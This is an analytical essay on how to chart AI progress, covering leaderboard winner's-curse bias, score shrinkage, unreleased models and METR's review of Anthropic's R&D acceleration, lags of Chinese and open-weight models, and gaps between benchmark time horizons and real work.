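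The bias is much larger in robot trials with few attempts. If a robot succeeds half the time, its score over 20 attempts has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. If ten such robots take the test, the winner will score about 67% on average. A reader could easily mistake the winner's score for a real advance over the other nine.

The bias shrinks quickly when one system is clearly better than the rest. If one of two systems has a true lead of 3s, the top score overstates the better system's ability by less than 0.01s on average, because the other system rarely scores higher. The jump of 6.6 points to o1-mini is therefore large enough to trust under any of the published error ranges. GPT-5 Pro's lead of 0.29 points over GPT-5 could easily be noise.

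The record line can't fall, so a lucky score stays on it until another model beats that score. If a model scores 2 points too high, a better model that comes out in the meantime may never appear on the line.

The bias affects the line's slope less than its height. A constant bias would raise the whole line without changing its slope. If the number of equally good contenders grew from two to 20 over two years, with s at 1, the bias would grow from 0.56 to 1.87 points. That would add about 0.65 points a year to the slope, roughly a twentieth of Epoch AI's 14. The winner's curse is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that the best models are improving quickly, though it is a good reason to doubt which model is first.

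### Retesting, shrinkage and ranges of ranks

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again and publish the second result. For the ten equal robots, the winner's second score would average 50%, because its luck on the first test would not carry over. Averaging the two scores would keep half the luck and give about 58%.

It's better to retest the top few systems than only the first, since the best system may have come third by chance. But if the chart maker then publishes the highest of the second scores, the winner's curse returns in a milder form. To avoid this, the tester can choose the winner from one set of attempts and report its score from another.

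Running more attempts in the original test also helps, but the error falls only with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving the bias takes four times as many. For language models, a retest should use new questions as well as new runs, because a model that was lucky in which questions the test included will be lucky again if the questions are the same.

Chart makers who can't run a test again can shrink the scores towards the average:

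adjusted score = mean + B × (score − mean)

B = true variance / (true variance + s²)

The true variance is the spread in real ability between the systems. Subtracting s² from the variance of the observed scores gives an estimate of it. Suppose ten robots average 50% over 20 attempts each, and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The observed variance is 225, of which about 125 comes from chance, so the true variance is about 100 and B is 0.44. If the winner scored 75%, its estimated ability shrinks to 61%.

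Shrinkage doesn't change the order if every system had the same number of attempts, but it can if the numbers differ. On the same assumptions, a robot with four successes in five attempts shrinks from 80% to 55%, while one with 70 in 100 shrinks only from 70% to 66% and takes the lead. This result is fairer, and it addresses RoboArena's problem of policies ranking near the top after a handful of trials.

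Shrinkage understates a breakthrough by treating part of it as luck. When o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.6 points, a formula based on the spread among older models would have pulled its score back towards theirs, even though the gain was real. A chart should therefore show the raw score beside the adjusted one.

A range of ranks is more useful when the reader mainly wants to know which system is first. To estimate it, the chart maker draws a random score for each system from its range of plausible values, ranks the results, and repeats this thousands of times. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within 1.5 points of each other. If their errors are independent and bell-shaped, Claude Fable 5 has only about a 42% chance of being the best of the four. It's still the best single guess, but it's much safer to say that one of these four leads.

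None of these corrections works properly if developers hide some of their attempts, because the chart maker needs to know how many versions were tested. A company that privately tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score gets a benefit of 1.54s, though the chart shows only one entry. A rival that submits a single version of the same quality gets no benefit and will usually seem worse.

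Some of the gain from private testing can be real. If the ten versions differ in ability, the highest scorer is probably one of the better ones, so it makes sense for a company to release it. Retesting the released version keeps the real gain and removes the luck. Leaderboards could also publish a score for every submission, or require developers to declare how many versions they tried.

### The best system and the best of every system

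A record line follows the best single system, while the composite frontier combines the best results of several systems. Suppose a test has ten problems, and model A solves problems 1 to 6 while model B solves problems 4 to 8. The best single model's score is six, but the composite frontier's score is eight, because A and B together solve all but the last two problems.

Luck inflates the composite frontier more than it inflates a record line. Suppose ten equally good robots each try 16 tasks, with 20 attempts per task and a true success rate of 50% on every task. A robot's average over the 16 tasks has a quarter of the error of its score on one task, so the best average will be only about 4 points too high. The composite frontier takes the highest score on each task separately, so it will be about 17 points too high, and adding more tasks won't reduce that error.

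Testing one model at a time understates what a group of models can do between them, while taking the highest of several noisy scores overstates it. A study of 21 language models on 16 benchmarks, published in June 2026, allowed for both errors. The benchmarks covered subjects such as coding, medicine and factual accuracy. For each one, the researchers compared the top model with the best that all 21 could achieve for the same cost.

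Choosing the best model for each question cut the error rate by 54%. Also choosing among repeated attempts raised the reduction to 82%. If the top model got 20% of questions wrong, these reductions would lower that to about 9% and less than 4%, respectively. The combined models could also match the top model's accuracy at 85% lower cost. In simulations, the advantage over the best single model grew almost steadily as the questions covered a wider mix of topics.

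These are upper limits, because the study assumed that someone would pick the right answer whenever it appeared. A user who has ten different answers and no way to check them can't get the same benefit. On a question with four options, for example, ten random guesses will include the right answer 94% of the time. The gains are more realistic for code with good tests or mathematical proofs that software can verify, because a program can then do the selecting.

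A chart of language models should therefore show the best single model as the leader, and give the composite frontier its own line with a note on how the selection worked. A large gap between the two lines means that different models are good at different things, so calling one model the leader is less informative.

### When the best model isn't public

Unreleased models make the end of a record line too low, which is the opposite of the error luck causes. If scores rise by 14 ECI points a year, a model that stays private for three months could put the public line about 3.5 points behind. That's more than twice the 1.5-point correction for luck when the leader is the best of ten models with o3's level of error.

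The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

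METR's researchers had unusually broad access. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what they could use, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training compute, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

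The public can see much less. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose which of them depended on the removed material. So readers have to take a lot on trust, including METR's finding that there were no clear bottlenecks ahead, which METR itself isn't confident in.

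Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what caused the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a reasonable argument for hiding research methods but would be a weaker one for hiding scores, because scores show how good a model is, not how to build it.

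METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's technical document for a released model, Haiku 5.5, had given a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

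The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. All three came after Claude Fable 5's public record in June.

The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. thezvi argues that the unreleased models matter more for the shape of the line. Their internal scores make it hard to claim that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos, a model from earlier in 2026, and then continued at its old pace. Someone looking only at public models could still make that claim.

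A rough calculation from Epoch AI's public scores shows how much such estimates depend on the end date. Anthropic's best public score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5. The second rate is 1.7 times the first. But if the second period ends on 1 September 2026 instead of 9 June, with no new record in between, the ratio falls to 1.3. The lower ratio makes the summer look like a pause in progress, when Anthropic was training better models that the public couldn't use.

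The choice of company also matters. The record line for all developers rose about 15 points a year up to October 2025 and 18 points a year from then until June 2026, a ratio of only 1.2. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models, and that other choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The site is a weak source for those numbers, but they fit the pattern in Epoch AI's data. Part of Anthropic's acceleration probably comes from catching up with OpenAI, which it used to trail. Infobae reports that METR also considered this kind of explanation, since Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

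Taking the redacted evidence into account, METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for around 80% of it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

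Private models can also affect decisions about safety. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration in AI research. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. An outsider who relied on a public record line would have had little chance of noticing if they had.

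Chart makers can't simply add the missing models, because Anthropic's internal index isn't on the same scale as Epoch AI's, and including one company's private results would give it an advantage over companies that kept theirs secret. Chart makers can instead label the line "best public model", mark the date of the last data, and treat the line as a lower limit on the best model any developer has. An estimate of the private lead belongs in a note beside the chart, with its range, because nobody outside the companies can yet plot it as a point.

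## Summarising the rest: averages, weights and months behind

A record line leaves out every system that never led. A chart maker can describe those systems by an average score or by how far they trail the leader. Either way, the result depends heavily on choices readers may not notice.

### Five summaries of the same scores

The five invented systems from the first section scored 75, 55, 52, 50 and 48 in their second year. Here are five ways to turn each year's scores into one number.

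| Summary | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 60 | 75 |
| Power mean, p = 10 | 52.9 | 64.5 |
| Mean | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| Upper quartile | 52 | 55 |
| Median | 50 | 52 |

The median stays at 52 whether the leader scores 75 or 100. That's an advantage if the top score is a fluke, but a drawback if it's a breakthrough that everyone will soon be able to buy.

The mean weights every system equally, so the leader does affect it. But four of the five systems are below the mean in year two, so it describes a typical system poorly.

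An upper quantile is the score that a chosen share of the systems fall below. The upper quartile, with three-quarters of the systems below it, describes good systems without depending on the best one. Upper quantiles need a large field, though. With only five systems, the 90th percentile is 67 if the chart maker interpolates between the top two scores and 75 if they take the nearest actual score. With 200 systems, it would be roughly the 20th-highest score, and the choice of method would hardly matter.

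The chart maker can also weight each system by how much people use it. If the leader gets 60% of all use and the others get 10% each, the average is 65.5. If the leader is expensive and gets only 4%, with 24% for each of the others, the average is 52.2. For robots, the obvious weight is the number of units in service.

Weighting by use is the best choice for a reader who wants to know what people are getting from AI today, because many people have good reasons not to use the leader. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the cost of running language models through a long simulated cyberattack. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open-weight models. Someone who can accept V4-Pro's weaker results gets about 70 runs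 for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

Companies often keep their usage figures private, and the weights depend on whether the chart maker counts users, requests or money. A count of robots in service includes those that nobody uses. A weighted average can also fall when no system has changed. It would drop by 13 points if people switched to cheaper systems, moving from the first pattern of use above to the second.

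### The power mean

The power mean gives the leader extra weight without ignoring the others:

power mean = ((1/n) Σ xᵢ^p)^(1/p)

The power mean is the p-th root of the ordinary mean of the n scores, each first raised to the power p. At p = 1 it equals the ordinary mean. As p grows, the largest score dominates the sum, and the result approaches the leader's score.

| p | Power mean in year two |
|---|---|
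| 1 | 56.0 |
| 2 | 56.8 |
| 5 | 59.8 |
| 10 | 64.5 |
| 50 | 72.6 |
| No limit | 75 |

It's hard to tell from the value of p how much weight the leader gets. When one system gains a point, the power mean M rises by about:

(1/n) × (xᵢ / M)^(p − 1)

At p = 10, an extra point for the leader raises the result by 0.78, compared with 0.03 for the median system. Few readers would guess from "p = 10" that the leader's progress counts 27 times as much as the median system's.

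Some readers want a measure like this. Someone worried about misuse, for example, might care most about the strongest system but worry more if several others are close behind it. However, the data don't determine whether p should be 5 or 10, and the choice changes the result by almost five points.

The power mean also needs a scale with a real zero, such as the share of tasks completed. The ECI and Elo ratings don't have one, because their zero points are arbitrary. If we add 100 to the five invented scores, calculate the power mean at p = 10 and subtract 100 from the result, we get 59.2 instead of 64.5. The same steps would leave the ordinary mean and the median unchanged.

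For most charts, it's simpler to print the leader's score and the median side by side and let readers decide how much each one matters.

### Newcomers and missing laggards

Suppose two new companies enter the invented field in year two, and both of their systems score 20. The mean falls from 56.0 to 45.7, below its year-one value of 46.6, and the median falls from 52 to 50, its year-one value. Both measures now show no progress over the year, even though no system got worse and buyers have more choice.

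The same thing happened within one family of OpenAI models. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on 5 March, averaged 156.9. Twelve days later, OpenAI released the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, which scored 148.7 and 146.2 and lowered the family's average to 152.2.

Testing mostly strong systems raises the mean instead, as with METR's smaller set of models. If a tester with a small budget skips the two weakest invented systems, the year-two mean is 60.7 instead of 56.0. The error is worse if the selection changes over time. A chart with all five systems in year one and only the top three in year two would show the mean rising by 14.1 points instead of the actual 9.4.

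One remedy is to follow a fixed group of systems, but the group goes out of date as companies withdraw old models. Another is to report the score at a fixed place in the ranking, such as third. Weak newcomers can't lower the third-best score, so it stays at 52 in the example. The chart maker can also count the systems that have reached a useful score. Three of the invented systems scored at least 50 in year one and four in year two, with or without the newcomers. Both the fixed place and the count still require the tester to include every strong system.

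### First place and tenth place on Chatbot Arena

Stanford HAI has compared the leading chatbot with the one at a fixed rank. Its 2025 AI Index reported that the Elo gap between the first and tenth models on Chatbot Arena had narrowed from 11.9% to 5.4% in about a year. The 2026 edition instead gives the spread of the top 15, which was about 46 points, with the leader at around 1,510. The gap between first and tenth was therefore at most about 3%, because the tenth model can't be further behind than the fifteenth.

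The percentages don't mean much, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Chatbot Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the 3% would become less than 2% with no change in the votes. The chance of winning is a better measure. A lead of 46 points means that voters would prefer the leader to the fifteenth model about 57% of the time, not counting draws.

The top 15 also came from only five companies. Five were versions of Claude and four were versions of Gemini, so some of the close scores belong to models from the same company. With one model per company, the scores are further apart. The eight companies that Stanford HAI plots ranged from Anthropic at 1,503 to Meta at 1,335, a gap of 168 points, which means voters would prefer Anthropic's model to Meta's about 72% of the time.

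The top four companies were within 25 points of each other in March 2026, down from about 97 in the previous edition. But Meta's score had hardly moved since early 2025, so Stanford HAI's conclusion that model performance is converging applies to the top companies and not to everyone behind them.

### From a gap to a lag

A government can't tell from a gap of 25 points or 3% how long its lead will last, so many charts convert gaps into months. They do this in several ways, which give different answers even for a single model.

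Suppose a laggard comes out on 1 June 2026 with an ECI of 155. The record rose from 154.7 to 155.6 on 5 February, and the leader now has 161.3. The 154.7 dates from 11 December 2025. (The dates are the release dates of GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, and the scores are close to Epoch AI's.)

| Method | How far behind |
|---|---|
| Since the last record below 155 | 172 days |
| Since the first record above 155 | 116 days |
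| Since the date when a straight line between those records reaches 155 | 153 days |
| Gap to the leader | 6.3 points |
| Gap to the leader at 14 points a year | 5.4 months |

The first two results are limits. The best public model was slightly worse than the laggard in December and slightly better in February, so the frontier passed 155 between those months. A chart that prints only "116 days" shows just the limit more favourable to the laggard.

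scaling01 prefers to compare fitted trend lines, which treats both groups alike and shows whether the lag is growing. But if the laggards have just made a sudden improvement, the fitted line will hide it.

Small revisions to the scores can move the result by months. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159.35, which would put our laggard 4.35 points or 3.7 months behind. In the later scores used for the list of 17 records, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.71, and the same calculation gives 5.8 months. GPT-5.2 Pro also moved up, from 154.19 to 155.07. That is just above 155, so the two limits change from 116 and 172 days to 172 and 195. (All this assumes that the laggard's own score stays at 155, though a new estimate could change that too.)

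The lag also grows by one day every day until the laggards release something better. If they released nothing all summer, the 116 days would become 208 by 1 September. A lag measured on release day is always at its lowest, so it shouldn't go on the same chart as an average over several months.

### Looking backward and looking forward

All the methods so far are backward-looking, because they measure how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now. A forward-looking lag measures how long the laggards will take to reach the score that the leader has now. If progress is steady, the two are:

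backward-looking lag = gap ÷ leader's rate of progress

forward-looking lag = gap ÷ laggards' rate of progress

With a gap of 6.3 points and a leader improving by 14 points a year, the backward-looking lag is 5.4 months. The forward-looking lag is 7.6 months if the rest improve by 10 points a year and 3.8 months if they improve by 20. The two lags are equal only when the leader and the rest improve at the same rate.

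The backward-looking lag is easier to defend because it uses only events that have already happened. But many people who ask about lags, such as officials preparing for a dangerous capability to spread, need the forward-looking lag, which is a forecast.

scaling01 estimated both for Chinese models in July 2026, just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. On a preliminary ECI of 155.5, Kimi K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind the American frontier. To look forward, scaling01 extended the Chinese trend until it matched Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched on 7 April. The lines meet in March 2027, 11 months after the launch, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. With Moonshot's own trend instead of China's, the lag is 8.6 months.

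The forward-looking lag is therefore about twice the backward-looking one. It's also much less certain, because Epoch AI had no score for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 had to convert one from Anthropic's internal index. The 11 months run from Anthropic's launch, so less than eight months were left when scaling01 made the estimate.

### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Published lags for Chinese and open-weight models range from just over one month to 14.

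| Who is behind | Measured on | Lag behind the leaders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | ECI, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model | ECI, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Open-weight models | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
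| Open-weight models | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, an open-weight model | AISI's cyber tests, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, its successor | Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Much of the variation comes from the rule for "caught up". For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It then averaged the time elapsed since those dates. To test significance, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the other model in at least 5% of the resampled versions.

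This rule is lenient, because the closed model can come out ahead in 95% of the versions and still count as matched. Noisier scores also make the lag look shorter, because a weak model is then more likely to win by luck. Epoch AI uses the rule to avoid claiming a difference that the data can't establish. That is fair, but many readers will take "four months behind" to mean that open models now equal the closed models of four months ago.

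The gap averaged 8 points over the same period (90% range 7 to 11). At 14 points a year, that is about seven months, which supports the stricter figure of six months. A chart with room for only one number should show either six months or the gap in points, which doesn't depend on the rule.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and agentic tasks, and Kimi K3 is good at both. In Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, but these included no cyber tests and no demanding mathematics. On FrontierMath, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which had come out seven months earlier. Its lag would be close to zero on a chart of coding alone and more than seven months on a chart of hard mathematics. In scaling01's fitted trends, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on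 the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

Stanford HAI reached the most optimistic conclusion for China. Its 2026 report says the performance gap with the United States has "effectively closed", because the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 39 points on Chatbot Arena. With that lead, voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. This is good evidence that ordinary users would notice little difference, but their everyday questions may not show which model is better at hard ones.

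Gaps on older tests can also close because the leader has little room left to improve. During 2024, the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that the leading models have nearly mastered. On MMMU, which also uses images, it fell only from 13.5 to 8.1.

### Private tests and cyber tests

Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret. Epoch AI thinks their developers may tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks, which would make its estimate of the lag too short.

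A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, tried to measure the difference. For each benchmark, it set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and recorded the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. It left out thresholds where an important model was missing from the data. The lag was roughly four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones.

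Some of the extra lag may come from the testing. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and hosting faults can lower a model's score slightly. But this is unlikely to explain a lag almost twice as long, so the public-test figures probably understate how far open models lag.

Averages of completed catch-ups also leave out the ones that haven't happened yet. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) looked at WeirdML, a private test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Eleven months after the release of OpenAI's first o1 model, no open model had matched it on this test, so the lag was still growing. The average lag on the ECI at about that time was three months.

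AISI measured only cyber capabilities. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, which puts it four months behind. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

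AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it has fewer tests of that kind and a model may stall because it lacks persistence rather than cyber skill. Even so, the range of four to seven months slightly understates how far behind open models are as a group. On the network attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model at cyber tasks even when it was released.

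In most of its 2025 tests, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months, so open models seem to be catching up in this area. But Epoch AI's estimates of the lag in general ability rose from three months to four over a similar period. Both findings could be right, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities.

A model can also have a short backward-looking lag and still be far less capable than the current best. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI had seen some of the largest jumps in cyber capability in its testing in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.2 had caught up only with the models from before those jumps.

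## Which measure predicts which event

People who disagree about whether to watch the best AI system or the ordinary ones are often trying to predict different events. An AI system could do a month's worth of programming without help years before AI makes a visible difference to productivity, and a chart that helps predict when the first will happen may not help much with the second.

### Why one system can be enough

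When an AI system will first do something depends only on the best performer. The main question behind the AI 2027 scenario, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was of this kind. The group's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains that it forecast when the leading company would internally develop a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. A rival's weaker model can't fulfil that forecast, however many people use it.

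Achieving something for the first time can still take more than a strong model. Someone has to think of trying it, give the model the right tools and pay for a long run. Two weaker models working together might also succeed before the best single model does. The record line is therefore a better guide to when an achievement becomes possible than to when it first happens.

Some dangers also begin with one system. The clearest case is AI that speeds up AI research, because a company whose models do this doesn't need anyone else's. Anthropic's warning threshold is the point at which its AI lets it make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. An industry average wouldn't help Anthropic decide when those precautions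 are due.

Other dangers arise only when a capability is cheap or widely available. A model used only inside a company can't help a stranger commit fraud. For these dangers, the forecaster has to take the date when the leading system reaches the capability and add the time that others take to catch up.

That lag has been short so far, about four months for open-weight models in early 2026 by Epoch AI's more lenient rule. It could grow, because followers have been able to read published research and train on the answers of public models, and a leader can withhold both. If someone stole a copy of the leader's model, the lag would shrink to almost nothing.

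The lag would also change if AI sped up the leader's research more than everyone else's. Suppose the leader and its followers both gain 14 ECI points a year, with the followers four months, or 4.7 points, behind. The leader's rate then doubles to 28 points a year while the followers' rate stays at 14. A year later, the gap is 18.7 points. The followers have reached the score that the leader had eight months earlier, so the backward-looking lag has doubled. But they will need another 16 months to reach the leader's present score.

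METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before is some evidence for this kind of acceleration. 80,000 Hours reports that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough may have started the speedup but can't explain why it has lasted. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it, but leave open how much came from AI. METR saw internal data that Imas and Garicano didn't, but outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because METR's report is redacted. If Imas and Garicano are right, rivals could keep up by spending more, and the old lags would be a better guide.

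### Why the economy may not follow the leader

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay. *AI as Normal Technology* separates three stages, in which people invent a method, build products with it, and then use those products and reorganise their work around them. Better models speed up the first stage. The last stage depends on training, law, liability and habit, which change at their own pace, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

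Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they rearranged whole factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. A chart of the best model's score would not have predicted either number well.

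The survey is now old, and revenue has since grown faster than slow diffusion might suggest. The combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $30.4 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the rate for OpenAI and Anthropic alone was about $6.4 billion a year earlier, which implies nearly fivefold growth. People clearly didn't need decades to find uses for the models. But spending isn't the same as productivity, because a company can buy a great deal of AI while it is still working out what to do with it.

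Reliability is one reason for the delay. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls METR's usual standard of 50% success a low bar and points out that there are no figures for 95% or 99%. Programmers can often rerun a failed attempt, but a payroll department has to pay all its staff.

METR has also tried to measure cost directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending on an AI agent and spending on a person would produce the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. Of six models, only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, and the highest horizon was $3,300. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain. The models also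 started from a program that people had already improved 78 times, so their horizon would probably be higher on easier work.

Buyers also have to trust a system and like using it. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade companies to hand over work. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. Most of the feedback collected in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* was negative.

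The mismatch between test scores and usefulness predates chatbots. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models had passed the human score on a reading test by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks.

An average weighted by how much each model is used is a better measure of economic effects than the median model on a chart. Success rates and costs in real workplaces would be better still for forecasting productivity, but AI companies had published hardly any such data until September 2026.

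### Naam's comparison with real work

In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam used the new figures to attack forecasts based on benchmarks. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared METR-style time horizons with the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google actually give to AI. The length of task at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in OpenAI's favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

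For the benchmark side, Naam used a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. This gave horizons of about six hours, 41 times Google's figure, and about nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's. The original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At 14 ECI points a year, the rule of thumb implies a doubling every 4.3 months, so real work would be about 22 months behind the benchmark if both grew at the same rate. That would delay the forecasts without refuting them. More importantly, Naam argues that the two don't grow at the same rate. He finds that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

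OpenAI's data come from a November follow-up to its September report on research inside the company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives success rates without human help for tasks of different lengths, in March and October. They allow a rough check on Naam's claim if we assume that success falls with task length along the usual S-shaped curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(task length)

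Here p is the success rate, and a and b are constants to fit. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the two-to-four-hour band is about 2.8 hours, and that of the four-to-eight-hour band is about 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
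| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon hardly moved, which agrees with Naam. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6 times in seven months, a doubling about every five months, which is close to the pace on METR's chart. The same data therefore support "real work is far behind and barely catching up" and "real work is improving almost as fast as the benchmarks", depending on the success rate. The 80% figures are the weaker of the two, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the two bands. (October's 16 minutes matches Naam's number partly by luck, since this check leaves out his adjustment.)

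The difference may arise partly because some requests fail for reasons that have little to do with the model. If 15% of requests were too vague for anyone to complete, even a perfect system would succeed at most 85% of the time, and its 80% horizon would be very short. Naam adjusted for this, but he had to estimate how many requests were affected.

The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models. If a researcher delegates more monitoring, the overall rate will rise without any change in the AI. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the improvement. They could also hide improvement if researchers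 delegate harder work as the models get better.

Naam accepts that the groups he criticises had expected a gap between benchmarks and real work. METR knew that an expert familiar with a project can finish a task up to ten times as fast as the skilled outsiders whose times its benchmark uses. AI 2027 had also said that performance on real work might lag behind benchmark times.

METR (2026) had published much of this criticism itself in January. Its note reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A factor of 33 between tidy programming tasks and everyday research is large, but it is within the range METR had already found between different kinds of task.

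METR's original 2025 study also gives a partial answer on growth. METR rated each task for messiness, based on features such as unclear goals and changing conditions. Models did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict, but they improved at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves. If that held for real work, Naam's gap would be a fixed delay. But none of METR's longer tasks scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, and writing a good research paper would score at least 9. The study therefore didn't test the kind of work Naam has in mind.

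Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is almost uninformative about whether AI will replace workers, because software scores every task automatically, almost none of the tasks penalizes mistakes, and none involves dealing with other agents. He also objects that the human times come from a small and unrepresentative group. These are good reasons not to read "12 hours" as a day and a half of someone's job, but weaker reasons to ignore the trend, since the benchmark had the same flaws when scores were low.

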